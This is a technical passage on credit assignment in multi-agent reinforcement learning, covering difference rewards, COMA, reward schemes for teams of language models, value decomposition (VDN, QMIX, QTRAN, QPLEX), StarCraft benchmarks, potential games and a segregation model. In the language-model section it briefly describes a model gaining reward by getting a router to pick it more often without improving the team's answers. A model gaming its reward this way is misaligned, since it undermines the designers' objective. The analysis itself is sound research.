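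That factor comes from a comparison with greedy search, which is a weak baseline. The runs were too short for better search methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on. The experiment also counted time steps rather than calculations. A greedy search scores one new subset per step, while a system with difference rewards needs a counterfactual score for every agent. In this problem those scores take little computation, because removing one device changes only one term in each sum in the formula for ε.

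Wonderful life rewards also worked better than a common reward on other problems. Wolpert and colleagues gave each of 20 items an agent that chose which bin to put it in, with the shared goal of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, a method that combined learning agents with simulated annealing came within one bin of the best result in 72% of runs if the agents had wonderful life rewards, and in none if they had a common reward. Lawson and Wolpert used agents to set 200 control voltages on simulated circuits with random wiring, so that the circuits would add or multiply. A common reward was only marginally better than simulated annealing, while wonderful life rewards were considerably better. For simple logic gates, however, annealing was adequate and finished in minutes instead of hours.

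### COMA

Few problems have a formula as convenient as the one for ε. In a simulated battle or a warehouse, finding out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently usually takes another simulation, so a team of n agents needs n extra simulations. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method that replaces these simulations with a neural network. COMA was an early use of difference rewards in deep learning.

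COMA trains a central network, the critic, to estimate Q, the team's expected return for each joint action in each state. Each agent's training signal is

Q(the joint action taken) − Σ π(u) Q(the same joint action with u in place of the agent's action),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions u, and π(u) is the probability that its policy gives to u. This is an aristocrat reward with an estimated G. If an agent's three actions have estimated values of 10, 4 and 1 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 6.4. The agent gets 3.6 for the first action, −2.4 for the second and −5.4 for the third.

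Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the aristocrat reward for agents that learn the value of each action, because the average depends on the agent's policy and the policy depends on the reward. COMA avoids this circularity by using policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly. The adjustment is on average proportional to Σ π(u) × ∇ln π(u) × reward, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. A baseline b that is the same for all the agent's actions adds

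b × Σ π(u) ∇ln π(u) = b × ∇ Σ π(u) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting the average therefore changes the noise in each update but not its average direction.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action the agent could take, so it never has to list every joint action. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on the video game StarCraft. All the units shared one policy network, but each chose its own actions based on its narrow field of view. COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods with learned critics, and its best teams performed nearly as well as central controllers that saw the whole battlefield. Other methods split the critic's estimate into one part per agent. This is called a factored value function, which differs from a factored reward.

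### Training teams of language models

In a team of language models, an action is a whole message, so an algorithm can't list the alternatives and average over them. Often the team also gets only one reward, for the final answer. Giving that reward only to the agent whose answer the system used makes it more specific, but the resulting reward isn't factored.

Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which two models answer a question and a program called a router uses the first model's answer with probability 0.8. If both answers are correct, removing the first model would change nothing, so its contribution is 0, yet it earns 0.8 on average. If the first model is wrong and the second is right, the first model's contribution is −0.8, but it earns 0. In each case, its reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from the other model. A model can therefore gain by getting the router to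 pick it more often, without improving the team's answers.

Ben-Gal and Tong also proved that a common reward and a valid difference reward lead to the same average update, so difference rewards can help only by reducing noise. In their experiments on grade-school maths problems, a team of nine agents learned faster with a difference reward than with a common reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the two rewards. This fits the idea of learnability, since fewer teammates add less noise.

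*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward starts from the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this difference is 1 when the Thinker's reasoning turns a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 when it doesn't change whether the answer is correct, and −1 when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the pair's result with its own solo result.

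On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, this method beat a common reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for each of four base models. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also made extra calls to the program that checks answers, so the two rewards were not compared with equal computing budgets. Li and colleagues argue that a common reward encourages free-riding because an idle Thinker shares the credit for a right answer. But a Thinker that contributes also shares the credit, and the average update still favours whatever improves the answer.

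*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers with search tools. It starts from the Shapley formula, but the full calculation is intractable, so it uses a difference reward, removing one worker at a time and measuring the change in the final result. The total reward also includes the team's result and a score for valid tool use. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive contributions. The trained system averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best rival team, which was rewarded only for the common result. Because the rewards differed in more than one way, the difference reward may not account for the whole gain.

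### Maestro and MASPO

"Credit assignment" can also mean dividing credit within one agent's output. In *MAESTRO*, by Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025), several agents each propose several solutions, and a central agent picks one and explains its choice to the group before the next round. Only the central agent is trained. Its reward depends on whether the chosen answer is correct and how good the explanation is. The training method applies the reward for the choice only to the words that state it, so a long or fluent explanation does not get credit for a correct answer. It separately trains the agent to rank the explanations for better candidates above those for worse ones.

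The table shows accuracy for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC).

| System | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Best other method on each test | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Maestro without training | 87.0% | 23.7% |
| Maestro, one reward for the whole output | 88.7% | 26.3% |
| Maestro, separate training for choice and explanation | 89.3% | 28.5% |

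The way the team was organised, before any training, accounted for roughly half of the gain over other methods on GSM8K and about two-fifths on AMC. Yang and colleagues also split success into coverage, the chance that at least one proposal is correct, and identification, the chance that the central agent then picks a correct one. Before training, identification on AMC was 0.455 and accuracy was 23.7%, which implies that only about 52% of problems had a correct proposal. Even a perfect central agent could not have exceeded 52% accuracy, and the agents that wrote the proposals received no reward for raising coverage.

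Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, improve the agents' prompts and leave the models themselves unchanged. One language model suggests new prompts for one agent at a time, and an evaluator model compares the results with those of the old prompt, without needing the correct answers. The score for a new prompt is

0.4 × (the agent's own output is better) + 0.4 × (share of the next agents whose outputs are better) + 0.2 × (the final answer is better),

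averaged over a batch of ten tasks. This score is not factored. A prompt that improves an agent's output and those of all the agents after it, but not the final answer, gets 0.8. A prompt that improves only the later outputs and the final answer gets 0.6. Yet in tests of different weights, the best results came from putting most of the weight on the agent's own output and the next agents' outputs. Those signals are closer to the agent's own work and may be easier to learn from.

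MASPO partly makes up for this by looking for cases where an agent meets its local aim but doesn't help the system as a whole. It flags a task if the agent's own output improved but the final answer did not, or at least one of the next agents did no better. It then passes at most three of these failures to the model that writes new prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six maths, science and coding benchmarks for agents working in sequence.

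| Prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% |
| MASPO | 70.4% |
| MASPO, random tasks in place of flagged failures | 69.7% |
| MASPO, scoring only the agent's own output | 67.8% |
| Earlier single-agent method with the same number of evaluator and optimiser calls | 67.9% |

Scoring an agent by its effect on other agents added 2.6 points, and using the flagged failures added another 0.7. Much of the total gain came from one set of graduate-level science questions, on which accuracy rose from 47.7% to 58.1%. MASPO added 2.7 points to a hierarchical team's starting score of 68.3%.

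### The cost of asking "what if?"

Most of these methods estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For language models that communicate only in text, a designer can find out by replacing a message and rerunning the team from that point. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called C3. For each message, C3 samples several alternatives from the same agent, runs each one to the end several times, and compares each one's average reward with that of the others.

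This made it possible to check a critic's accuracy. On a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by running each one 16 times. Rankings from only 4 runs had a correlation of 0.69 with that reference, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16 runs. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29, and it still fell short with up to four times as much data. When trained on maths problems, the two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, 74.5% with one score shared by all messages, and 69.3% with a critic.

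The same paper identifies a problem with deleting an agent, the method Li and colleagues use. Later agents then read something they would never normally see, such as an empty message, which causes an error that extra runs do not remove. The error is the same for every message an agent might have written at that point, so it does not affect which message looks best, but it makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

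Rerunning a team takes more computation as the team grows. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation C3 needs rises with the number of messages and the length of the record. In a chain of ten agents, with four alternatives for each message and four runs of each alternative, C3 generates 40 alternatives and 720 later messages, compared with 10 messages for a single run. In a chain of two, C3 can need less computation than ordinary training because it reuses the early messages. Eight runs that share two versions of the first message take 10 messages in total, while eight separate runs take 16.

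More computation doesn't help much if a message hardly affects the result. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain but 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. In the longer chain, the noise was about one and a half times as large, and the real differences between the alternatives were about a fifth as large.

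An accurate rerun also requires that every tool result, stored memory and routing decision that affects what follows be either recorded or sampled again from the right distribution. If an agent's message has already changed something in the outside world, restoring the text does not undo the change.

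## Splitting the team's value among the agents

Value decomposition avoids rerunning the team and leaves the common reward unchanged. During training, a central program learns to estimate the team's future reward by combining separate estimates, one per agent. After training, each agent uses its own estimate to choose the highest-scoring action.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced a deep-learning version, VDN, to prevent what the researchers called the lazy agent problem. Suppose two robots learn football with the team's goals as their reward, and one becomes the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker robot shoots, so that robot learns to stop shooting and never improves. The researchers saw this kind of failure in simple maze tasks when a single learner controlled both agents.

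VDN estimates the team's future reward as a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is everything agent i has seen and done, and aᵢ is its next action. After each step, the program compares Q_tot with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q_tot available at the next step. Suppose two agents' estimates are 3 and 2 and the target is 7. The sum is 2 too low, so training pushes both estimates up equally, even if only one agent did something useful. The estimates separate over many steps, as coefficients do in a linear regression. If the team tends to do well when agent 1 takes a certain action, whatever agent 2 does, the estimate for that action rises.

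VDN's agents all learn from the team's reward, whereas a difference reward changes what each agent learns from. VDN's estimates are not individual rewards, and Q₁ does not predict any reward that agent 1 will receive. Adding 100 to every value of Q₁ and subtracting 100 from every value of Q₂ changes neither the sum nor either agent's choice. For this reason, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the estimates as utilities rather than value functions. They cannot serve as shares of credit the way Shapley values can.

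### The individual-global-max condition

Agents can safely act on their own estimates only if their separate choices add up to the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. If h is the list of all agents' histories and a is a joint action, the condition is

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)),

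where argmax means the action with the highest value. The condition also makes training cheaper, because the target requires the highest Q_tot at every step. For ten agents with ten actions each, the program can find it by checking 100 individual estimates instead of 10 billion joint actions.

A sum satisfies the condition because an agent's action affects only its own term. QMIX, which *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes in full, replaces the sum with a more flexible mixing function:

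Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent,

where s is the full state of the world. The inequality means that f never decreases when an agent's estimate rises. To see why this is enough, start from any joint action and switch the agents, one at a time, to the actions they each rate highest. No switch lowers an agent's estimate, so no switch lowers f. The final joint action is therefore at least as good, by Q_tot, as the one at the start.

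In practice f is a small neural network with no negative weights. A second network sets those weights from the full state, so an agent's estimate can matter a lot in one state and little in another. The agents need neither network after training.

The extra flexibility can change what a team does. In a test from the same paper, agent 1 first picks one of two games. The first game always gives the team 7. In the second, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if they differ and 0 if both choose A. In the sum that best fits the second game, the best outcome has a value of 6.5, so under VDN agent 1 picks the first game and the team gets 7. QMIX fits the second game exactly, so agent 1 picks that game and the team gets 8.

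VDN satisfies IGM even here, because its agents choose the joint action with the highest Q_tot. But its Q_tot is wrong, and IGM doesn't prevent this because it only relates the agents' estimates to the learned Q_tot.

For some problems, such as the two rescuers with unreliable signals, no set of individual estimates satisfies IGM for the true values. When both signals point to the same door, both rescuers should go through it. Each rescuer sees only its own signal, so its estimates would have to favour the door that signal points to. When the signals conflict, the rescuers would then split up and incur the penalty, whereas a planner who saw both signals would send them through the same door.

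### A game that defeats a sum

Son and colleagues illustrated the limits of VDN and QMIX with a game in which two agents receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

No sum can reproduce this table. The payoffs for both choosing A and both choosing B require

Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) + Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) = 8 + 0 = 8.

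To match the payoffs when one agent chooses A and the other chooses B, the same four numbers must add up to −12 − 12 = −24.

QMIX cannot reproduce it either. If agent 1 rates A at least as high as B, then f must give (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B), but (A, B) is worth −12 and (B, B) is worth 0. If agent 1 rates B higher, then f must give (B, A) at least as high a value as (A, A), but (B, A) is worth −12 and (A, A) is worth 8. The same problem arises whenever the ranking of an agent's actions depends on what its partner does at that moment.

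If all nine joint actions are equally common in the training data, the best-fitting sum assigns −6.2 to the corner worth 8, −4.9 to the cells worth −12 and −3.6 to the cells worth 0, so the agents avoid A. Against a random partner, A earns −5.3 on average, while B and C earn −4, so the best action looks worst, as in the climbing game. Fitting a sum removes some of the noise from the partner's choices, but it ranks the actions in the same order as these averages.

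In the experiment, Son and colleagues trained each method on 20,000 steps of random play. The VDN and QMIX agents both settled on joint actions worth 0. QMIX's estimates were about −8 for every cell in the first row or column and about 0 for the rest.

QMIX could have done better within its constraint. Estimates of 8 for the corner and −6 for every other cell also satisfy the constraint, and their total squared error is 288, compared with 320 for QMIX's estimates of −8 and 0. They would have led both agents to the corner. The failure therefore came from the training process as well as from the constraint. The worse solution is harder to escape when agents mostly take the actions they currently favour, because nearly all the new data then comes from a cell worth 0, where the better solution's estimate is −6.

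### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN learns the joint values with a separate, unrestricted network, Q, and uses a sum only to choose actions. If a* is the joint action made up of the agents' individual favourites, QTRAN aims for

ΣQᵢ + V = Q at a*, and ΣQᵢ + V ≥ Q at every other joint action.

V corrects for what the agents cannot see and does not depend on their actions. The sum of the agents' estimates is highest at a*. Once corrected by V, the sum equals Q at a* and is never below Q elsewhere, so no other joint action can have a higher Q than a*. In the three-by-three game, V is zero, and one solution gives each agent an estimate of 4 for A and 0 for B and C. The sums are then 8 when both agents choose A, 4 for the cells worth −12, and 0 for the rest. The sum of 4 is far above −12, but this does no harm because it is still below 8.

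QTRAN's agents found the corner. They also did better than the VDN and QMIX agents in a hunting game where two or more predators had to catch the prey together and a predator that caught it alone was penalized. With four predators and large penalties, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

QTRAN needs two extra networks and is harder to train. Enforcing the inequality exactly would mean checking every joint action, so QTRAN instead adds a penalty to the training loss when a sampled action violates it. The simpler of its two versions never reached a positive score in the hardest hunting game.

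Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, instead built IGM into the network. They split each agent's estimate into Vᵢ, the value of its best action, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is zero for that action and zero or negative for the others. Then

Q_tot = ΣVᵢ + Σλᵢ(h, a) × Aᵢ,

where every weight λᵢ is positive. Q_tot is highest when all the advantages are zero, so the agents' favourites always form the best joint action. Unlike QMIX, QPLEX lets the weights depend on the joint action.

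That is enough to fit the three-by-three game exactly. Suppose the Vᵢ add up to 8, and B and C each have an advantage of −1. If only one agent picks B or C, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12, and if both do, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. QPLEX can in principle represent every set of values that satisfies IGM, but it must learn a weight for each agent in each joint action. Larger weight networks learned a version of the game faster, but Wang, Ren and colleagues used a small one for StarCraft because complex networks were harder to train efficiently.

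### Getting stuck despite a flexible form

A method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for stable points, joint actions that the agents still favour after training on the data and weights those actions produce. They found that QPLEX can have several poor stable points, so its result depends on where training starts. In WQMIX, a version of QMIX that gives less weight to poor joint actions, the best joint action is sometimes not a stable point.

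The proposed remedy is to train in rounds. Each round subtracts the payoff the agents have already found and replaces any negative result with zero. In the three-by-three game, if the agents have settled on 0, the next round's table would have 8 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Action A would then carry no risk, so even a method restricted to non-decreasing mixing functions could find the corner.

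Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, took the opposite approach and removed QMIX's constraint altogether. Their version found the best joint action in matrix games when agents mostly chose the actions they currently rated highest, and it outperformed methods with the constraint. They also offer a proof that solutions which fit the payoffs perfectly but violate IGM are unstable under this kind of exploration. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this proof, which cannot be right as stated. The training loss is a weighted sum of squares, so a perfect fit has zero loss, the minimum, and gradient descent has no downhill direction in which to leave it.

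### StarCraft results

For years, the main test of these methods was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the game's software controls the enemy. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, and researchers compare methods by the percentage of battles won.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports results on 14 maps, with five training runs per method and 32 test battles at each evaluation. The final median win rate, averaged over the maps, was 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN, 31% for agents that learned independently and 18% for COMA, the method that estimates difference rewards with a central critic.

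QMIX's lead had little to do with the wider range of values it can represent. Its learned mixing functions were usually close to weighted sums. QMIX performed nearly as well when the researchers removed the nonlinear step but kept the extra network layer. They concluded that the layer mainly made training easier.

Researchers later reported further gains. Wang, Ren and colleagues tested QPLEX on 17 maps with six runs each, and its average win rate was at least 10 percentage points above those of the other methods. WQMIX did about as well as QMIX overall. QTRAN came last, despite its success in the matrix games.

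In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) suspected that many of these gains came from details of the code. They tuned the same kinds of settings for every method, including the optimiser, the network size and how long agents kept exploring. The table compares the resulting win rates with those from the original QMIX experiments.

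| Battle | VDN, original | QMIX, original | VDN, retuned | QMIX, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 21% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 1% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0% | 3% | 87% | 84% |

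With better tuning, VDN went from winning almost no games to winning almost all of them on several maps, even though it still simply added up the agents' values. Average scores over nine harder maps and a hunting task were 94.9% for QMIX, 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for WQMIX. The original comparisons had therefore reflected tuning as much as the methods themselves. Tao and colleagues describe SMAC's payoffs as nearly monotonic, which helps explain why QMIX's monotonicity constraint hurt it so little there.

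Methods that do not split the team's value also caught up. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts policies directly, on SMAC and three other cooperative benchmarks. With little tuning, PPO performed about as well as the methods that learn action values. MAPPO, its multi-agent form with a central value estimate, became a common baseline.

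### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

SMAC's fixed maps were a weak test because agents could partly solve them while hardly reacting to what they saw. Its successor, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions. In one five-against-five battle, for example, each unit has a 45% chance of being a marine, 45% of being a marauder and 10% of being a medic craft, according to *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

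SMACv2 is much harder, at least with limited training. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports that MAPPO won 17.7% of battles on one five-against-five map after about 3 million steps, and 1% on a ten-against-eleven map after 2.3 million.

Value decomposition remains competitive on these benchmarks. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents S2Q, which also tracks the values of actions that are not currently the best, so that agents can switch to them when their estimates change. S2Q beat the other methods on every SMACv2 map in the comparison. *QSIM* adds a correction for overestimated values to QMIX. On eight of the original SMAC maps, it raised average win rates and made them vary less between runs. In both cases, the developers of the new method ran the comparison,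 and Hu, Harding and colleagues found that such comparisons are sensitive to tuning.

No method wins consistently in broader tests. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), QMIX outperformed independent Q-learning in several scenarios. MAPPO did well in most, but a version of PPO with no central value estimate beat it in three. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on tasks with no opponent, such as cooking, pushing boxes and fetching warehouse shelves. Many methods with leading results on SMAC did worse than standard baselines on these tasks.

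## When agents pursuing their own rewards optimise one common function

Agents often have rewards that nobody derived from G, as drivers in traffic do. In some games, these agents still all move towards higher values of one common function, as the two robots choosing between aisles did. This function makes the outcome easier to predict, but the outcome is good for the group only if the function rises and falls with G.

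### Potential games

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard definition in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent i switches from action a to action b and the others stay put,

uᵢ(b, others) − uᵢ(a, others) = Φ(b, others) − Φ(a, others),

where uᵢ is agent i's reward. The same Φ, the potential function, has to work for every agent.

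Suppose the agents take turns, and each changes its action only if that raises its own reward. Every change then raises Φ, so the group can never return to an earlier joint action. If there are finitely many joint actions, the changes must stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its action alone. The argument requires only that Φ rises whenever the reward of the agent changing its action rises, even if the amounts differ. Games with this weaker property are called ordinal potential games.

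The agents have to switch one at a time. If two robots that each want an aisle to themselves switch at the same moment, they could keep leaving one aisle together and meeting again in the other. The process can also be slow, because the number of switches may be exponential, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

The main examples are congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources such as roads, and a resource's value to each user depends only on how many agents use it. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the general potential, which extends the sum for the two aisles to any number of agents and resources. Every finite exact potential game is equivalent to some congestion game.

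### The potential is not the total reward

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 whatever its partner does, so the number of defectors is an exact potential.

| Joint action | A's reward | B's reward | Total reward (G) | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only A defects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Only B defects | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
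| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Here G equals 6 minus the potential. As self-interested agents raise the potential from 0 to 2, each step lowers G by 1, until it reaches 4, the lowest total in the table.

The potential does not measure how much the group loses as players switch from cooperating to defecting. Yildiz uses a version of the game in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 0, and mutual defection pays 1 each. As the number of defectors rises from zero to one to two, the potential is again 0, 1 and 2, but the total payoff falls from 10 to 6 to 2.

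One can test whether a game has an exact potential by adding up what each switching agent gains over four single switches that lead back to the starting point. The game has an exact potential only if every such loop adds up to zero. In Yildiz's version, the loop through all four joint actions gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If one agent's reward for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the loop gives 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. It still has an ordinal potential, and the agents still end up defecting.

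### A housing model

In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves can end up completely segregated. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, solved a similar model exactly. Their city has many blocks of H homes each, with at most one agent per home. All agents are of one kind, and segregation means that some blocks are crowded while others are empty. An agent's utility depends only on the density ρ of its block, which is the share of homes with someone in them:

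u(ρ) = 2ρ if ρ is at most 1/2, and

u(ρ) = m + 2(1 − m)(1 − ρ) if ρ is above 1/2.

An agent's utility is 1 in a half-full block, which is the maximum. It is m, a number between 0 and 1, in a full block, and almost 0 in a nearly empty one. G is the total utility U. There are half as many agents as homes, so U is highest when every block is half full.

At each step, the model picks a random agent and a random empty home in another block. The agent moves there with probability

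1/(1 + e^(−C/T)), where C = Δu + α(ΔU − Δu).

Δu is the change in the agent's own utility and ΔU is the change in the total, so ΔU − Δu is the effect on everyone else. The agent gives that effect a weight α, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it considers only G. T is a temperature that adds randomness. When T is close to zero, agents nearly always make moves with a positive C and refuse moves with a negative C. Grauwin and colleagues call C a cost, although a higher C makes a move more likely.

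Selfish agents in this city do not maximise U. They maximise a function that Grauwin and colleagues call the link, L. To calculate it, fill each block one agent at a time and add up the utility each agent has on arrival. For a large block, the sum is H times the area under the utility curve from 0 to ρ:

ℓ(ρ) = ∫₀^ρ u(r) dr.

When an agent moves from a block of density ρ₁ to one of density ρ₂, L changes by u(ρ₂) − u(ρ₁). This equals the change in the agent's own utility, so L is an exact potential.

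Crowding into fewer blocks raises the link because the first agents to arrive in an empty block have low utility, and fewer blocks means fewer such arrivals. With m = 0.5, the link is 0.5 per agent if every block is half full. It is 0.63 per agent if agents fill 58% of the blocks to a density of √3/2, about 0.87, and leave the rest empty. Selfish agents therefore end up in the segregated city, where their average utility is 0.63, instead of the 1 they would have if every block were half full.

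The evenly mixed city is also a Nash equilibrium, because every agent already has the maximum utility of 1, but it is unstable. If agents' choices are slightly random, an agent will sometimes move to a slightly worse home. Its old block is then less than half full, so its former neighbours are more likely to leave too, and the block empties.

For other values of α, the agents maximise αU + (1 − α)L. With m = 0.5 and almost no randomness, this gives the following cities.

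| α | Density of occupied blocks | Share of blocks empty | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 42% | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 25% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0% | 1 |

To find where segregation gives way, start from half-full blocks and pack the agents slightly more densely into fewer blocks. If density rises by a small amount δ, the link per agent rises by δ and average utility falls by 2(1 − m)δ. Packing raises the agents' combined function as long as 1 − α is greater than 2(1 − m)α. The mixed city therefore becomes stable at

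α = 1/(3 − 2m),

which is 1/3 for m = 0, 1/2 for m = 0.5 and 0.71 for m = 0.8. If m is above 2/3, selfish agents fill their blocks completely, and a small α does not change this. At m = 0.8, average utility starts to rise only once α passes 0.2.

The α term works like a tax on the harm a move does to others. Economists would expect only the full tax, α = 1, to produce the best outcome, so Grauwin and colleagues found it surprising that a much lower tax was enough. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen also simulated cities with two groups of residents in *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2018). A low tax greatly reduced segregation in some circumstances, and so did letting an agent's closest neighbours vote on moves.

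Jensen (2019), in *The politics of physicists' social models*, reports that even a tiny share of altruists can undo the segregation. Jensen, who helped build the model, sees its value as conceptual. It shows that segregation in a city does not prove that individuals want it, but it cannot explain segregation in real cities, because the causes there are far more complex.

### From the link to an effective free energy

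When the temperature T is above zero, agents sometimes make moves that lower their own utility, so the city keeps changing. Under the move rule, the probability of a move divided by the probability of the reverse move is e^(C/T). For selfish agents, C is the change in L, so in the long run each arrangement of agents in homes has a probability proportional to e^(L/T).

Many arrangements give the same list of block densities. If S is the logarithm of their number, which is the entropy of that list, the list has a probability proportional to

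e^(L/T) × e^S = e^((L + TS)/T).

The most likely densities maximise L + TS, where S is entropy. *Effective Free Energy for Individual Dynamics* (Grauwin, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) calls this quantity an effective free energy with its sign reversed. Restoring the sign gives −L − TS, which is a cost of −L minus S/β, where β = 1/T. The city therefore minimises a free energy, but the cost term is −L for selfish agents, whereas it would be −U in a free energy built on the collective objective.

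At low temperatures the link dominates, and at high temperatures entropy spreads the agents evenly, even when this leaves them worse off. For example, if fewer than half of the homes are occupied, the agents would be better off gathering in half-full blocks.

Agents pursuing their own rewards do not always optimise a common function. Grauwin and colleagues show that such a function exists only if, for any two agents making the same choice, each one's departure would have the same effect on the other. Identical agents always meet this condition, but mixed populations often do not.

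The same formula applies to teams with a common reward, for which G itself is a potential. If the agents in the climbing game took turns under this move rule at T = 1, they would spend about 55 (e⁴) times as long at the joint action worth 11 as at the one worth 7. But to get from 7 to 11 they would have to pass through a joint action worth 0, so the switch could take a long time.

### Making G the potential

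A designer who can change the rewards can try to make the desired G the potential. An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how. Many drivers each choose between a road that always takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average time is 1 hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 hours.

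In terms of time, which drivers minimise, the potential is

x²/2 + (1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 1. The average time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Now charge each driver on the variable road a toll worth x hours, the delay that one more driver causes to the others. That road then costs 2x, the potential becomes x² + (1 − x), and selfish drivers minimise the average time.

Difference rewards make the collective objective G an exact potential for any team, so agents that improve their own rewards one at a time are sure to reach an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

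In reinforcement learning, "potential" can also mean the function Ψ used in potential-based shaping, which adds γΨ(next state) − Ψ(current state) to an agent's reward. Ψ can be any function of the state. A designer might use shaping to give a warehouse robot early feedback as it approaches a shelf. Over a long run, the additions cancel out except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so they don't change any agent's preferences between policies. Shaping therefore differs from a toll, which is meant to change the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán points out that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, though it can change which one the agents reach.

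### How far an equilibrium can fall short

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible joint action. For rewards, it is the G of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible G, so 1 is ideal. Some sources use the inverse. For costs, it is the highest equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost, which is 1/0.75 = 4/3 for Pigou's roads. According to Garrido-Merchán, the price of anarchy for selfish routing is at most 4/3 in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

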